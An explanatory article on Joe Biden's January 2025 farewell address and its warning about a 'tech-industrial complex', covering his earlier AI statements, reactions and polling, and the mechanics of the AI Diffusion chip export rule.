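# Joe Biden's January 2025 farewell address and his last statements on artificial intelligence

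## Biden's last week in office and his earlier statements on AI

Joe Biden, president of the United States from January 2021 to January 2025, gave his farewell address from the Oval Office on the evening of 15 January 2025. He warned of a "tech-industrial complex", by which he meant a concentration of technology, wealth and political power that could endanger democracy, and called artificial intelligence (AI) perhaps the most consequential technology of all time. That same week, his administration issued a worldwide rule on exports of AI chips, and Biden signed an order opening federal land to AI data centers. Donald Trump, who had campaigned against Biden's AI policy, had won the presidential election two months earlier. He took office five days after the address and would decide whether to keep the rule and the order.

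### The week of 13 January 2025

On Monday 13 January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, often called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required exporters of advanced AI chips to seek a license for sales anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and some other buyers, as the law firm DLA Piper explained in *Commerce Department unveils new rules on responsible diffusion of artificial intelligence technology* (2025). The same day, Biden defended his foreign policy record in a speech at the State Department and claimed credit for "taking the lead in artificial intelligence", according to the transcript, *Joe Biden Discusses His Foreign Policy Record at the State Department* (2025). He also asked Trump to continue his work on AI and climate, a choice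 that the public radio network NHPR found somewhat surprising in *Biden puts AI and climate at the top of the list* (2025).

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, the data center order, on Tuesday 14 January. It told the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites where private companies could build and run AI data centers. (A summary on the legal commentary site Mondaq puts the signing on 15 January, but the order itself bears the earlier date.)

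On Wednesday 15 January, BIS issued a second rule, on the checks that companies must make when they sell advanced chips. Biden then published an open letter, *Letter to the Nation on the Biden-Harris Administration Record* (2025), which lists jobs, drug prices, veterans' care, climate and gun laws and the revival of the semiconductor industry but does not mention AI. He began his televised farewell address at 8 p.m. that day, according to the official record, *Farewell Address to the Nation* (2025). He left AI out of the letter but gave it a prominent place among the speech's warnings, which suggests that he did not regard it chiefly as an achievement. His term ended at noon on Monday 20 January, when Trump took the oath of office.

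The address, the order and the rule differ considerably in legal force. A presidential speech has none, though it may influence public opinion or prompt Congress to act.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, which must follow it within the limits of existing law. It affects private companies mostly through the leases, contracts and regulations that agencies then produce. A later president can revoke it with a signature.

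The chip export rule was an interim final rule, a regulation that takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments on it. Such a rule binds companies directly, and a company that breaks it risks heavy penalties under the export control laws. A new president can still get rid of it, but only through BIS, which must publish another rule to replace or withdraw it. BIS was taking comments on the chip rule until 15 May 2025, almost four months into Trump's term. Mondaq pointed out that this left the regulation's final form to the Trump administration. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said at the time that she fully expected the next administration might make changes.

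### Chips, model weights and data centers

The rule and the order both concern the physical resources used to make AI. Most advanced AI runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Chip designers first developed them to draw images for video games, which requires many simple calculations that the chip can do at the same time. AI developers found that their own work required the same kind of calculation. To train a model, they feed it very large amounts of text, images or other data, compare its predictions with the actual data, and adjust the model slightly to improve its next predictions. They repeat this an enormous number of times, and nearly all of the computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers.

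Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, called the model weights. They determine how the model responds to what a user types. Training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training. For this reason, the chip export rule covered the weights of the most powerful closed models as well as chips.

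An AI data center is one or more buildings that house thousands of GPUs, the cables that join them into one machine, the cooling equipment and the power supply. The largest draw as much electricity as a city. Chips pass through ports and customs, so a government can try to control which countries receive them, as the chip export rule did. Data centers need land, permits and a connection to the electricity grid, all of which can take years to arrange. A government that owns land can speed this up, as the data center order set out to do in the United States.

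### What Biden had said about AI since 2023

Biden was cautious about AI at first. In early April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, he met his council of science advisers. *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products* (Miller, 2023) reported that he said it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous, but that companies had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. In June he met AI researchers and business leaders in San Francisco. "I have a lot to learn," he told them, according to the transcript, *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In a comparison he would repeat, he also said that social media had already shown the harm a powerful technology can do without safeguards.

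On 21 July 2023, Biden announced at the White House that seven companies had agreed to voluntary commitments on AI, and their representatives joined him there. The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists the companies as Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Inflection AI, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. They promised to test their systems before release and publish the results, to protect the systems against theft and attack, and to label content that AI had made or altered. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he called the commitments "real" and "concrete", though no law backed them, and he said that managing the risks would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". He also said that emerging technologies could threaten "our democracy and our values". He had therefore voiced a worry about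 democracy before the farewell address, but in 2023 he linked it to the technology and spoke of the company leaders beside him as the people who would guide AI responsibly.

Biden's best-known phrase about AI dates from that autumn. On 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, he called AI "the most consequential technology of our time", according to the official transcript, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). The phrase does not appear in his San Francisco remarks of June or his July speech. It is also absent from *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023), the transcript of a 27 September meeting at which he spoke of AI's "profound risk" and added "we can't kid ourselves". He may have used the phrase earlier on a smaller occasion, but he most likely first used it publicly in October 2023. It soon became standard. In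 a June 2024 speech, published as *OSTP Director Arati Prabhakar on Harnessing AI to Achieve America's Great Ambitions* (2024), his science adviser said that Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called AI by this phrase. Biden used it again in his January 2025 farewell address, with the new addition "perhaps of all time", which the German broadcaster DW quoted in *Joe Biden warns against rising 'oligarchy' in final speech* (2025).

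Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about the most powerful AI systems they were developing and to share the results of safety tests. It also directed federal agencies to write standards and guidance on issues such as labeling AI-made content and housing discrimination. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

At the signing, Biden overstated what the order required. He said it would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", which sounds like a system of government approval. The order required companies to report, but they could then release their models without waiting for approval. APR's *Biden's legacy on AI policy* (2024), a radio report from the last weeks of his term, described the order more precisely, saying it made companies share some of their testing results and data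 with the government. Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense, and he compared its use here to wartime mobilization and the making of COVID vaccines.

In the October speech, Biden also said his administration had already acted to keep advanced AI chips from being used against US national security, a reference to the export controls that the January 2025 chip export rule would extend to the whole world. After signing, he went back to the podium to thank the people developing AI, telling them, "You've been incredibly responsible." At the same event, he criticized "Big Tech" for collecting children's personal data and asked Congress to stop it, but he said nothing about the wealth or political influence of the companies' owners.

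AI got less attention in Biden's State of the Union address to Congress on 7 March 2024. In a list of bills he wanted passed, near the end of a speech of more than an hour, he used two short sentences to ask Congress to "harness the promise of AI to protect us from peril" and to ban AI voice impersonations, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who attended, told Connecticut Public (2024) that she had congratulated Biden afterwards on being the first president to mention AI in a State of the Union address, and that he had replied, "yes, and we have to keep it safe". Congress did not pass the comprehensive AI legislation he had been asking for since 2023, which is one reason so much of his AI policy relied on orders and rules that a successor could undo.

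He spoke about AI at greatest length before a foreign audience on 24 September 2024, in his last speech to the United Nations General Assembly. In *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2024), he said AI could bring scientific progress at a pace never seen before but also carried "profound risks", including deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of real people) and bioweapons. He admitted that nobody knew how AI would develop. He asked how the international community should govern a technology that "countries and companies" were racing to build, and whether AI would serve ordinary people or give dictators stronger means of control. He said there might well be "no greater test of our leadership than how we deal with AI". He also allowed for faster change than before. In June 2023 he had predicted more technological change in the next 10 years than in the last 50.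 At the signing in October he said it might take only 5 years, and at the United Nations he gave a range of 2 to 10.

In New York, Biden had worried about the power of authoritarian governments. Two months later, he reached a limited understanding with one of them when he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that the two "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need for care in developing military AI. This is White House staff's wording, not a quotation from Biden. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the United States and China had never made such a statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement was one of principle, with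 no treaty text or means of checking that either side keeps to it. It was still a rare point of agreement between two governments otherwise competing over AI. According to the same readout, Biden also defended US limits on the technology that China could buy.

In these speeches Biden warned of fraud, bias, lost jobs, addictive social media, disinformation, new weapons and the tools of dictators. The farewell address was his first statement on AI to warn about the political power of American technology companies and their owners. What those owners did in the ten weeks after the election partly explains why he added this warning.

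### Technology executives and the incoming president

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, endorsed Trump in July 2024 and spent more than $250 million supporting his campaign. After the election, in December 2024, Meta and Amazon each pledged $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same amount of his own money. Google and Microsoft followed with $1 million each in January. Large companies commonly give to inaugurations regardless of which party won, so the donations alone are weak evidence of a political shift. Meta's is stronger evidence than the others because the company gave nothing to Trump's first inaugural fund in 2017 or to Biden's in 2021. Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all sent representatives to the White House in July 2023, when Biden announced the voluntary commitments.

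By the time of the farewell address, DW reported, Musk, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos were expected to have front-row seats on the platform with Trump's cabinet picks at the inauguration. All three attended on 20 January.

On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking program, in which independent organizations reviewed doubtful posts on Facebook and Instagram, and rely instead on notes written by users. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Republicans had made similar complaints for years. Asked whether the change was a response to his past threats against Zuckerberg, Trump answered "probably". Eight days after the announcement, Biden included the retreat from fact-checking among the dangers he described from the Oval Office.

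## The farewell address and the tech-industrial complex

Biden spent more than a third of his farewell address on other matters before he reached his warnings. He opened with that day's ceasefire deal between Israel and Hamas. He then compared American democracy to the Statue of Liberty, which sways in storms but does not fall, and went through his record on jobs, drug prices and chip factories. He next said he wanted to warn the country of "some things that give me great concern", according to the full text, *‘I Want to Warn the Country’* (Biden, 2025).

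### From the ultrawealthy to the technology companies

His first concern was the concentration of power among "a very few ultrawealthy people". He said that an oligarchy, meaning rule by a small and usually rich group, "is taking shape in America" and that it threatened democracy, basic rights and everyone's chance to get ahead. He named nobody and gave no figures. In the Associated Press report *Biden uses farewell address to warn an ultra-wealthy ‘oligarchy’*, Miller, Megerian and Long (2025) cited Federal Reserve data showing that the richest 0.1% of Americans hold more than five times the wealth of the poorer half of the country. The data are strong evidence that wealth is concentrated, but they don't show whether it also buys control of the government. Biden asserted that it did without arguing the point.

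Biden cited the fight against the "robber barons" as a precedent. These late nineteenth-century industrialists merged rival companies into trusts that dominated whole industries, such as oil. Congress outlawed such combinations in 1890, and the government later broke up some of the largest. Biden said that Americans had "busted the trusts" without punishing the wealthy, by making them play by the same rules as everyone else, and that his administration had done the same. His antitrust officials sued Apple and Amazon and continued cases against Google and Meta that had begun under Trump in 2020, but no court had broken up any of these companies by the time he left office.

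Biden next said that "powerful forces" wanted to use their unchecked influence to undo his climate policies for power and profit. These were the only specific policies he described the wealthy as trying to overturn, and they had little to do with technology companies.

He then praised American technology as an unparalleled source of innovation and said he saw "the same dangers" in the concentration of technology, power and wealth. This was the closest he came to defining the tech-industrial complex, a phrase he used once, just after quoting Eisenhower. He was more tentative about it than about the oligarchy, which he said was taking shape "today". He spoke of the "potential rise" of a tech-industrial complex that "could" endanger the country.

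As examples, Biden said that the free press was "crumbling", editors were disappearing, and social media was "giving up on fact-checking", so the country had to hold the platforms accountable. He treated two problems with different causes as one. Newspapers had been losing advertising income to the internet for two decades, while Meta had decided to end its fact-checking program only the week before.

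### What Biden said about AI

The AI passage is about 130 words long. Biden linked it to his warning about misinformation with the word "meanwhile". He never said that AI would make technology companies more powerful, although the passage's place in the speech suggests that he thought so.

Biden began by calling AI "the most consequential technology of our time, perhaps of all time." He had used the description since 2023, but "perhaps of all time" was new. He said that nothing offered "more profound possibilities and risks" for the economy, security, society and humanity. He did not explain why he ranked AI so highly.

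Biden named only one benefit of AI, its potential to help answer his call "to end cancer as we know it". He had led a federal cancer program, the Cancer Moonshot, as vice president, and relaunched it in 2022 with the goal of halving the cancer death rate within 25 years.

Biden warned that AI could create threats to rights, "our way of life", privacy, work and national defense "unless safeguards are in place". He did not say what the safeguards should be or who should write them, though he had been more specific in earlier speeches and in his 2023 executive order. Trump, who was about to take office, had promised to revoke that order.

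Biden spoke of AI's possibilities and risks together, and he used the word "existential" in the address only about climate change. ITIF, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund, overstated his alarm in *After Biden’s “Tech-Industrial Complex” Warning, Trump Has an Opportunity* (2025), which accused him of calling AI an existential threat to humanity.

Biden then said that AI must be safe, trustworthy and "good for all humankind", and that in the age of AI it was more important than ever that "the people must govern". The second remark could mean that elected governments, not company owners, should set the rules for AI, or that humans should not hand decisions to machines, as in his understanding with Xi about nuclear weapons. The first reading fits the rest of the speech better.

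Finally, he said that "America — not China" must lead the world in developing AI. This is compatible with his warning, since a country can want a strong industry and still want to limit what its owners can do in politics. There is some tension, though, because the companies most able to keep the United States ahead were largely the ones whose owners he was worried about. Critics made a similar complaint about his chip export rule and data center order.

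Biden then called for higher taxes on billionaires, an end to hidden campaign money, 18-year terms and stricter ethics rules for Supreme Court justices, a ban on stock trading by members of Congress, and a constitutional amendment stating that presidents are not immune from prosecution for crimes committed in office. The list included no AI measures, such as licensing, testing or liability laws, and no new law on social media, even though he had just demanded that the platforms answer for the harm they do. The tax and campaign finance reforms would still have affected the fortunes and political spending of technology owners.

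Miller and colleagues noted that Biden had done little in office to advance these causes. CBS News' *In final address, Biden warns of rise of "tech industrial complex"* said the Supreme Court and immunity proposals were unlikely to succeed. It also reported that he was backing term limits for the first time, although he had proposed them in July 2024.

### Eisenhower's two warnings

President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave his farewell address on 17 January 1961, three days before leaving office. He said that the United States had no arms industry until the Second World War, and that makers of ploughs could switch to swords when needed. The Cold War had forced the country to build a permanent arms industry. The defense establishment now directly employed three and a half million people, and the country spent more on military security each year than the net income of all American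 corporations, according to the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*. Eisenhower thought the country needed this industry, but he feared that the armed forces and their suppliers would gain "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" over the government.

Like Eisenhower, Biden warned about an industry that the country relied on, and he was concerned more with its influence over government than with lawbreaking. Both men also left much of the remedy to the public. Eisenhower put his trust in "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry", and Biden told viewers it was their turn "to stand guard".

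The comparison with Eisenhower's military-industrial complex fails because the two industries get their power from different sources. Arms makers depended on government orders, so Congress could in principle shrink the industry by cutting the defense budget. Google, Meta and Amazon earn most of their money from advertisers, shoppers and other businesses, so Congress would have to limit their influence through antitrust law, taxes, campaign finance rules or regulation of the platforms. No arms maker in 1961 had a direct channel to voters like X, which Musk owns, or Facebook, which Zuckerberg controls.

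For some companies this difference is small. SpaceX earns a lot from NASA and the Pentagon. Hartung (2025) argued in *High-Tech Militarists Are Hijacking the Trump Administration* that conflicts of interest were letting rich technology owners profit from public money. AI companies have since moved toward government work too. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, though they still depended far more on private customers and investors.

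Eisenhower also gave a second, less quoted warning, which Biden left out even though it is more relevant to AI. He said research had become so expensive that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars, but that there was also an "equal and opposite danger" that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". This can happen when officials cannot judge a technology themselves and have to rely on the people who build it. AI regulators are largely in that position because the companies know most about their own models, which is partly why Biden's 2023 order required companies to share test results. The second warning applies more strongly now than in Eisenhower's time, when the government paid for much of the research, because leading AI researchers mostly work for private companies and often own shares in them.

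Biden popularized the phrase "tech-industrial complex" but probably did not invent it. Writers had been adapting Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex" for decades. "Prison-industrial complex" was common by the late 1990s, and the American Civil Liberties Union published a report on the "surveillance-industrial complex" in 2004. Others had very likely used "tech" in the same way before 2025, since it is an obvious substitution, but no earlier use had become well known. The morning after the speech, Politico put Biden's phrase in the headline of its newsletter.

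### Reactions to the address

A Biden aide would not confirm to Politico that the president had meant Musk, but said that Musk "was certainly an example of one". CNN's Tausche, in *Biden warned of oligarchs*, thought the targets were clearly Trump and Musk. She also reported that some White House officials wondered whether they had driven Musk toward Trump. In 2021 the White House had left Tesla, the world's largest maker of electric vehicles, out of an event for such manufacturers because its workers had no union, and Musk was still complaining about it in 2024. "I think they miscalculated," a senior official told her. In the summer of 2020, Juleanna Glover, a former adviser to Musk, had sent Musk's phone number to everyone she knew in Biden's campaign and suggested that Biden call him, but the campaign ignored her, according to *Can Democrats afford to take on Big Tech?* (2026), on the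 website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

These accounts suggest that Musk's support for Trump resulted partly from a quarrel Biden could have avoided. They do not count against the warning, because a single offended donor was able to put a quarter of a billion dollars into an election, which is much the kind of power Biden was describing.

Trump's team said little in direct reply. Miller and colleagues reported that while Biden was speaking, Trump's incoming press secretary and communications director shared posts falsely claiming that the speech was prerecorded. The next day, Scott Bessent, Trump's choice for Treasury secretary, made a better point when he noted to Senator Bernie Sanders that Democrats had billionaire allies too. UnHerd (2025) made the same point and added that the party increasingly relied on affluent voters.

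Other critics questioned Biden's motives. In *Biden's Farewell F-You to Elon Musk*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Soave (2025) wrote that Biden began calling technology leaders an oligarchy only when they stopped obeying him. He also argued that officials had forced social media companies to remove dissenting posts, and that Musk and Zuckerberg became "oligarchs" by resisting. How far the government forced the companies is disputed. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit over such pressure because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. Even if Soave is right about Biden's motives, the companies could still have too much power, and his argument assumes that their decisions about speech matter a great deal.

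ITIF disagreed, arguing that business leaders should work with every new administration and that Democrats had not objected when President Obama dined privately with Steve Jobs and Zuckerberg. It also blamed Biden's lawsuits for pushing the industry to the right. Technology investors were already making that complaint before the election. Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, citing mainly Biden's policies on taxes, AI and cryptocurrency.

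The usual complaint on the left was that Biden had spoken too late, although Sanders told him he was "absolutely right". Common Dreams (2025), a progressive news site, noted that Biden had not used the word "oligarchy" in his most prominent earlier speeches and that the richest 0.1% had gained $6 trillion during his term. It quoted Branko Marcetic of the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, who called the speech "one last, tired bid for relevance", and the journalist David Moore, who recalled that Biden had accepted help in 2019 from a political fund led by private equity fundraisers.

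Scholars were more sympathetic, though they would not call the claim a fact. The law professor Richard Briffault told Putterman (2025), in *Is the United States turning into an oligarchy?*, that it was opinion and prediction with "a lot of evidence" behind it. The political scientist Graeme Robertson proposed a test that goes back to Aristotle: whether the billionaires around Trump would rule, and do so for their own enrichment. He added that a country can have free elections and an oligarchy at the same time. Putterman also reported estimates of the new administration's wealth. The total was over $382 billion, but only about $11.8 billion without Musk and others outside the cabinet, against about $118 million for Biden's cabinet. (Her employer, PolitiFact, had taken part in the Meta fact-checking program whose end Biden criticized.)

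### What voters thought

No pollster appears to have tested Biden's own wording from the address, but several asked similar questions. Two weeks after the speech, Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, surveyed 1,205 likely voters. Its report, *Voters Think Musk Has Too Much Influence* (2025), found that voters thought billionaires in general, and Musk in particular, had too much influence over federal decisions. In a later poll, reported in Alaska Native News' *72% of Americans Agree*, 61% of respondents thought billionaires had too much influence on politics, including 75% of Harris voters and 55% of Trump voters.

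On AI, the closest match to Biden's concern is a July 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2025), in which 59% said AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it. The Tech Oversight Project's *Majority of Americans Question Trump’s Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026) reports that Morning Consult polled 1,800 voters in December 2025 for a group that campaigns against the big technology companies. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) reports that 49% of those voters thought Trump was pursuing a pro-Big Tech agenda in AI policy.

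Industry-funded polling is more favorable to technology companies. The *National Tech Attitudes Survey* (2025), a poll of 2,020 registered voters by the trade group TechNet, found that 95% considered American technology companies' products useful. TechNet also reported that voters did not support breaking the companies up. However, people can like a company's products and still distrust its influence.

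Polls also differ on whether Americans fear these companies more than the government. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reported a June 2026 survey of 1,002 registered voters that found Big Tech was seen as the greater threat. A policy analyst quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation read recent Gallup data as showing more concern about big government. Timing and question wording may explain the difference.

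In April 2025, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to help medical advances and eliminate jobs, much as Biden had suggested. By March 2026, they were divided about its effect on health care, and more were concerned than excited about AI (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

### The companies' political power since 2025

Since Biden left office, the clearest evidence for his warning has been campaign money. In August 2025 Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation of AI. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Meta set up its own funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

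Technology investors also gained influence inside the government. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk isn’t the only tech leader* described people from smaller technology firms leaving lucrative jobs to join Trump's administration, aiming to overturn Biden's policies on AI and cryptocurrency. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the charity Oxfam that billionaires are 4,000 times more likely than ordinary people to hold political office. That figure covers every industry, so it is more relevant to Biden's warning about oligarchy than to his warning about a tech-industrial complex.

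Yet the industry has not always got its way. Major technology companies and investors wanted a ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. That December, Trump gave them part of what they wanted by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump on 29 September 2026. An admirer of Biden's speech could cite it to say that the companies were still negotiating their own duties with the president instead of obeying a law. A critic could point out that Biden had also settled for voluntary commitments in 2023.

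The best argument against the warning is that the president has mostly held power over the companies. Musk left the government in May 2025 and fell out with Trump within days, and Trump threatened to cancel federal contracts with Musk's companies. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop limits on their military use. Executives who can lose so much by displeasing a president may court him out of weakness. By Robertson's test, the evidence does not show an oligarchy, because the owners do not rule. It does support Biden's more cautious claim about technology, that a few companies and their owners could gain dangerous influence.

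Biden does not appear to have made another substantial statement on AI. He has given few speeches since leaving office, and the first major one, in April 2025, was a defense of Social Security.

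## The rule on exports of AI chips

Speaking to diplomats at the State Department on the afternoon of 13 January 2025, Biden said of AI, "We are in the lead and we must stay in the lead," according to Rev's transcript, *Biden Speaks on Foreign Policy Legacy*. He said that the country must not "offshore" AI as it once had computer chips, and that the United States and its closest allies had to lead to protect people's rights, safety and data. Two days later, he said in the farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI.

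American engineers invented the microchip, but over several decades their companies offshored most manufacturing, moving it to Asia. By the time Biden took office, Taiwan made nearly all of the most advanced chips. In 2022 he signed a law that spent tens of billions of dollars on bringing some of that work back. He feared that companies might move AI data centers abroad in the same way, for cheap power, quick permits and foreign state money. The comparison is imperfect because Taiwanese manufacturers gained skills that American companies lost, whereas an American company that builds a data center in Malaysia still owns the chips and the models.

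BIS issued the chip export rule the same day, but Biden did not mention it in the speech. He did not name it in the farewell address either, and he does not appear to have named it anywhere else. He left its public defense to officials, chiefly Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Raimondo said the rule would keep the most advanced AI away from foreign adversaries while sharing its benefits with partner countries. Sullivan said it would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries.

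In a fact sheet on the rule, the White House used Biden's verb, writing that the country must not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". These two aims were in tension, since the administration wanted other countries to buy American chips but did not want the largest clusters of them to be abroad.

### How the rule worked

The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The new rule required a license to export them to any country, with exceptions that depended mostly on where the buyer was located and where its parent company had its headquarters.

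Eighteen partners got the widest exception: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The White House slightly overstated the exception when it said that "no restrictions" applied to them. The rule's text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required buyers to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips on to companies outside the group. The exception also did not cover local branches of outside companies, such as an Indian firm's German subsidiary.

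BIS would presume that it should refuse licenses for exports to China, Russia, Iran, 19 other countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) lists them. BIS would apply the same presumption to companies from these places wherever they operated.

Limits on quantity applied to every other country, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI training in 2024, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing the rule's limits by the White House's GPU figures gives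 the same TPP per GPU.

| How a buyer in a capped country could get chips | Limit in TPP | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license | 26.9 million per buyer per year | about 1,700 |
| Licenses under the country's cap | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 | about 50,000 |
| Licenses under a cap raised by a government agreement | up to 1.58 billion per country | about 100,000 |
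| Status as a national validated end user | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company and country | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Status as a universal validated end user | 7% of the company's own total in any one country | no fixed number |

A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved in advance, so it does not need a license for each order. To qualify, a company had to meet strict security standards, report its chips to BIS twice a year and remove advanced Chinese chips from its supply chain. A company from any country not under embargo could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time.

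The limits on companies with universal status did more than any other part of the rule to carry out Biden's wish not to offshore AI. Only companies from the United States and the 18 partners could apply for this status, which let them build data centers in most of the world. They could put no more than 25% of their total computing power outside this group of countries, and no more than 7% of it in any single country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of it in the United States.

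The rule also required a license to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would by default refuse licenses for companies from outside the United States and the 18 partners. American and partner companies could store their weights in most other countries if the buildings were secure enough. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet.

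The rule exempted developers who published their models' weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, even if training them took more than 10^26 operations, because a buyer could download something better. Perkins Coie estimated that the 10^26 threshold was about double what the most advanced models of the time had needed, so the control affected no existing model when BIS issued it. xAI's Grok 3 probably passed the threshold a month later.

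### An example: Malaysia

Malaysia was one of the capped countries and was attracting many new data centers. If a Malaysian university had ordered 1,000 H100 chips, the order would have totaled 1,000 × 15,800, or 15.8 million TPP. Because this is below the 26.9 million limit, the exporter would have needed only some paperwork, not a license, and the order would not have counted against Malaysia's cap.

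A Malaysian cloud company ordering 20,000 chips would have used 316 million TPP. It would have needed a license, which BIS would have reviewed with a presumption of approval. The order would have left 474 million TPP, enough for 30,000 chips, for all other licensed buyers in Malaysia until the end of 2027.

If a second company had then asked for 40,000 chips, or 632 million TPP, the order would have exceeded the cap, and BIS's policy was to refuse anything above it. The Malaysian government could have solved this by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security, which could double the cap. The company could also have applied to become a national validated end user, a status that would have given it an allowance of 949.5 million TPP in the second quarter of 2025, separate from the country's cap.

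Because the rule capped total computing power, the number of chips a country could import depended on how fast they were. The familiar figure of 50,000 GPUs applied only to the H100. Nvidia's B200, which was replacing the H100 as BIS wrote the rule, has a TPP of about 36,000, so Malaysia's cap would have covered only about 22,000 of them.

### The case for the rule

Officials argued first that the rule would make smuggling harder. When exporters could send chips freely to a third country, a buyer there could resell them to China, and BIS had little information about where they had gone. With licenses, caps and regular reports, the agency would at least have known who was buying large quantities. In 2025 US prosecutors charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

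The caps were poorly suited to stopping smuggling, since a smuggler could operate well below them. A smuggler could also exploit the exception for small orders by setting up several companies and ordering 1,700 GPUs through each. Anthropic, one of the few AI companies to support the rule publicly, asked BIS to lower that threshold.

A second purpose was to limit remote access. A Chinese company that could not buy chips could rent them over the internet from a data center in another country. The law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that this was legal because BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. The January 2025 rule closed only part of this gap. Buyers using its main exceptions had to promise not to rent chips to companies from outside the United States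 and the 18 partners for training the most powerful closed models. They could still rent chips to those companies for running existing models.

The third argument was about where companies trained their most advanced models. A government could seize a large computing cluster on its territory, demand access to it, or use it as leverage over the United States. BIS added in the preamble to the rule, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that future models might help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons. If that is right, the location and security of the computers that hold such models matter even when the host country is friendly.

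### Objections from companies and capped countries

Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, attacked the rule on the day it came out. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. He also said it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. That was misleading, since the rule let exporters send chips without a license to any country not under embargo if the chips weren't designed or marketed for data centers.

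The complaint about the process had more merit. The White House said it had consulted companies, members of Congress and allies for ten months, and BIS gave companies 120 days to comply. But BIS published the rule in the last week of Biden's presidency and took comments only afterwards. The rule was also extremely complicated. Perkins Coie, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, thought it arguably contained the most complex export controls BIS had ever issued.

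The industry's main economic argument was that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued this in February 2025, although Microsoft was well placed to get universal status. Supporters replied that China could not make enough advanced chips even for itself. Jeffrey Kessler, a Trump official, gave them some support that June when he told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. The supporters' reply answers the objection for the rule's first years but not for later ones, because a government that expects American chips to be limited permanently has a reason to help a Chinese supplier grow.

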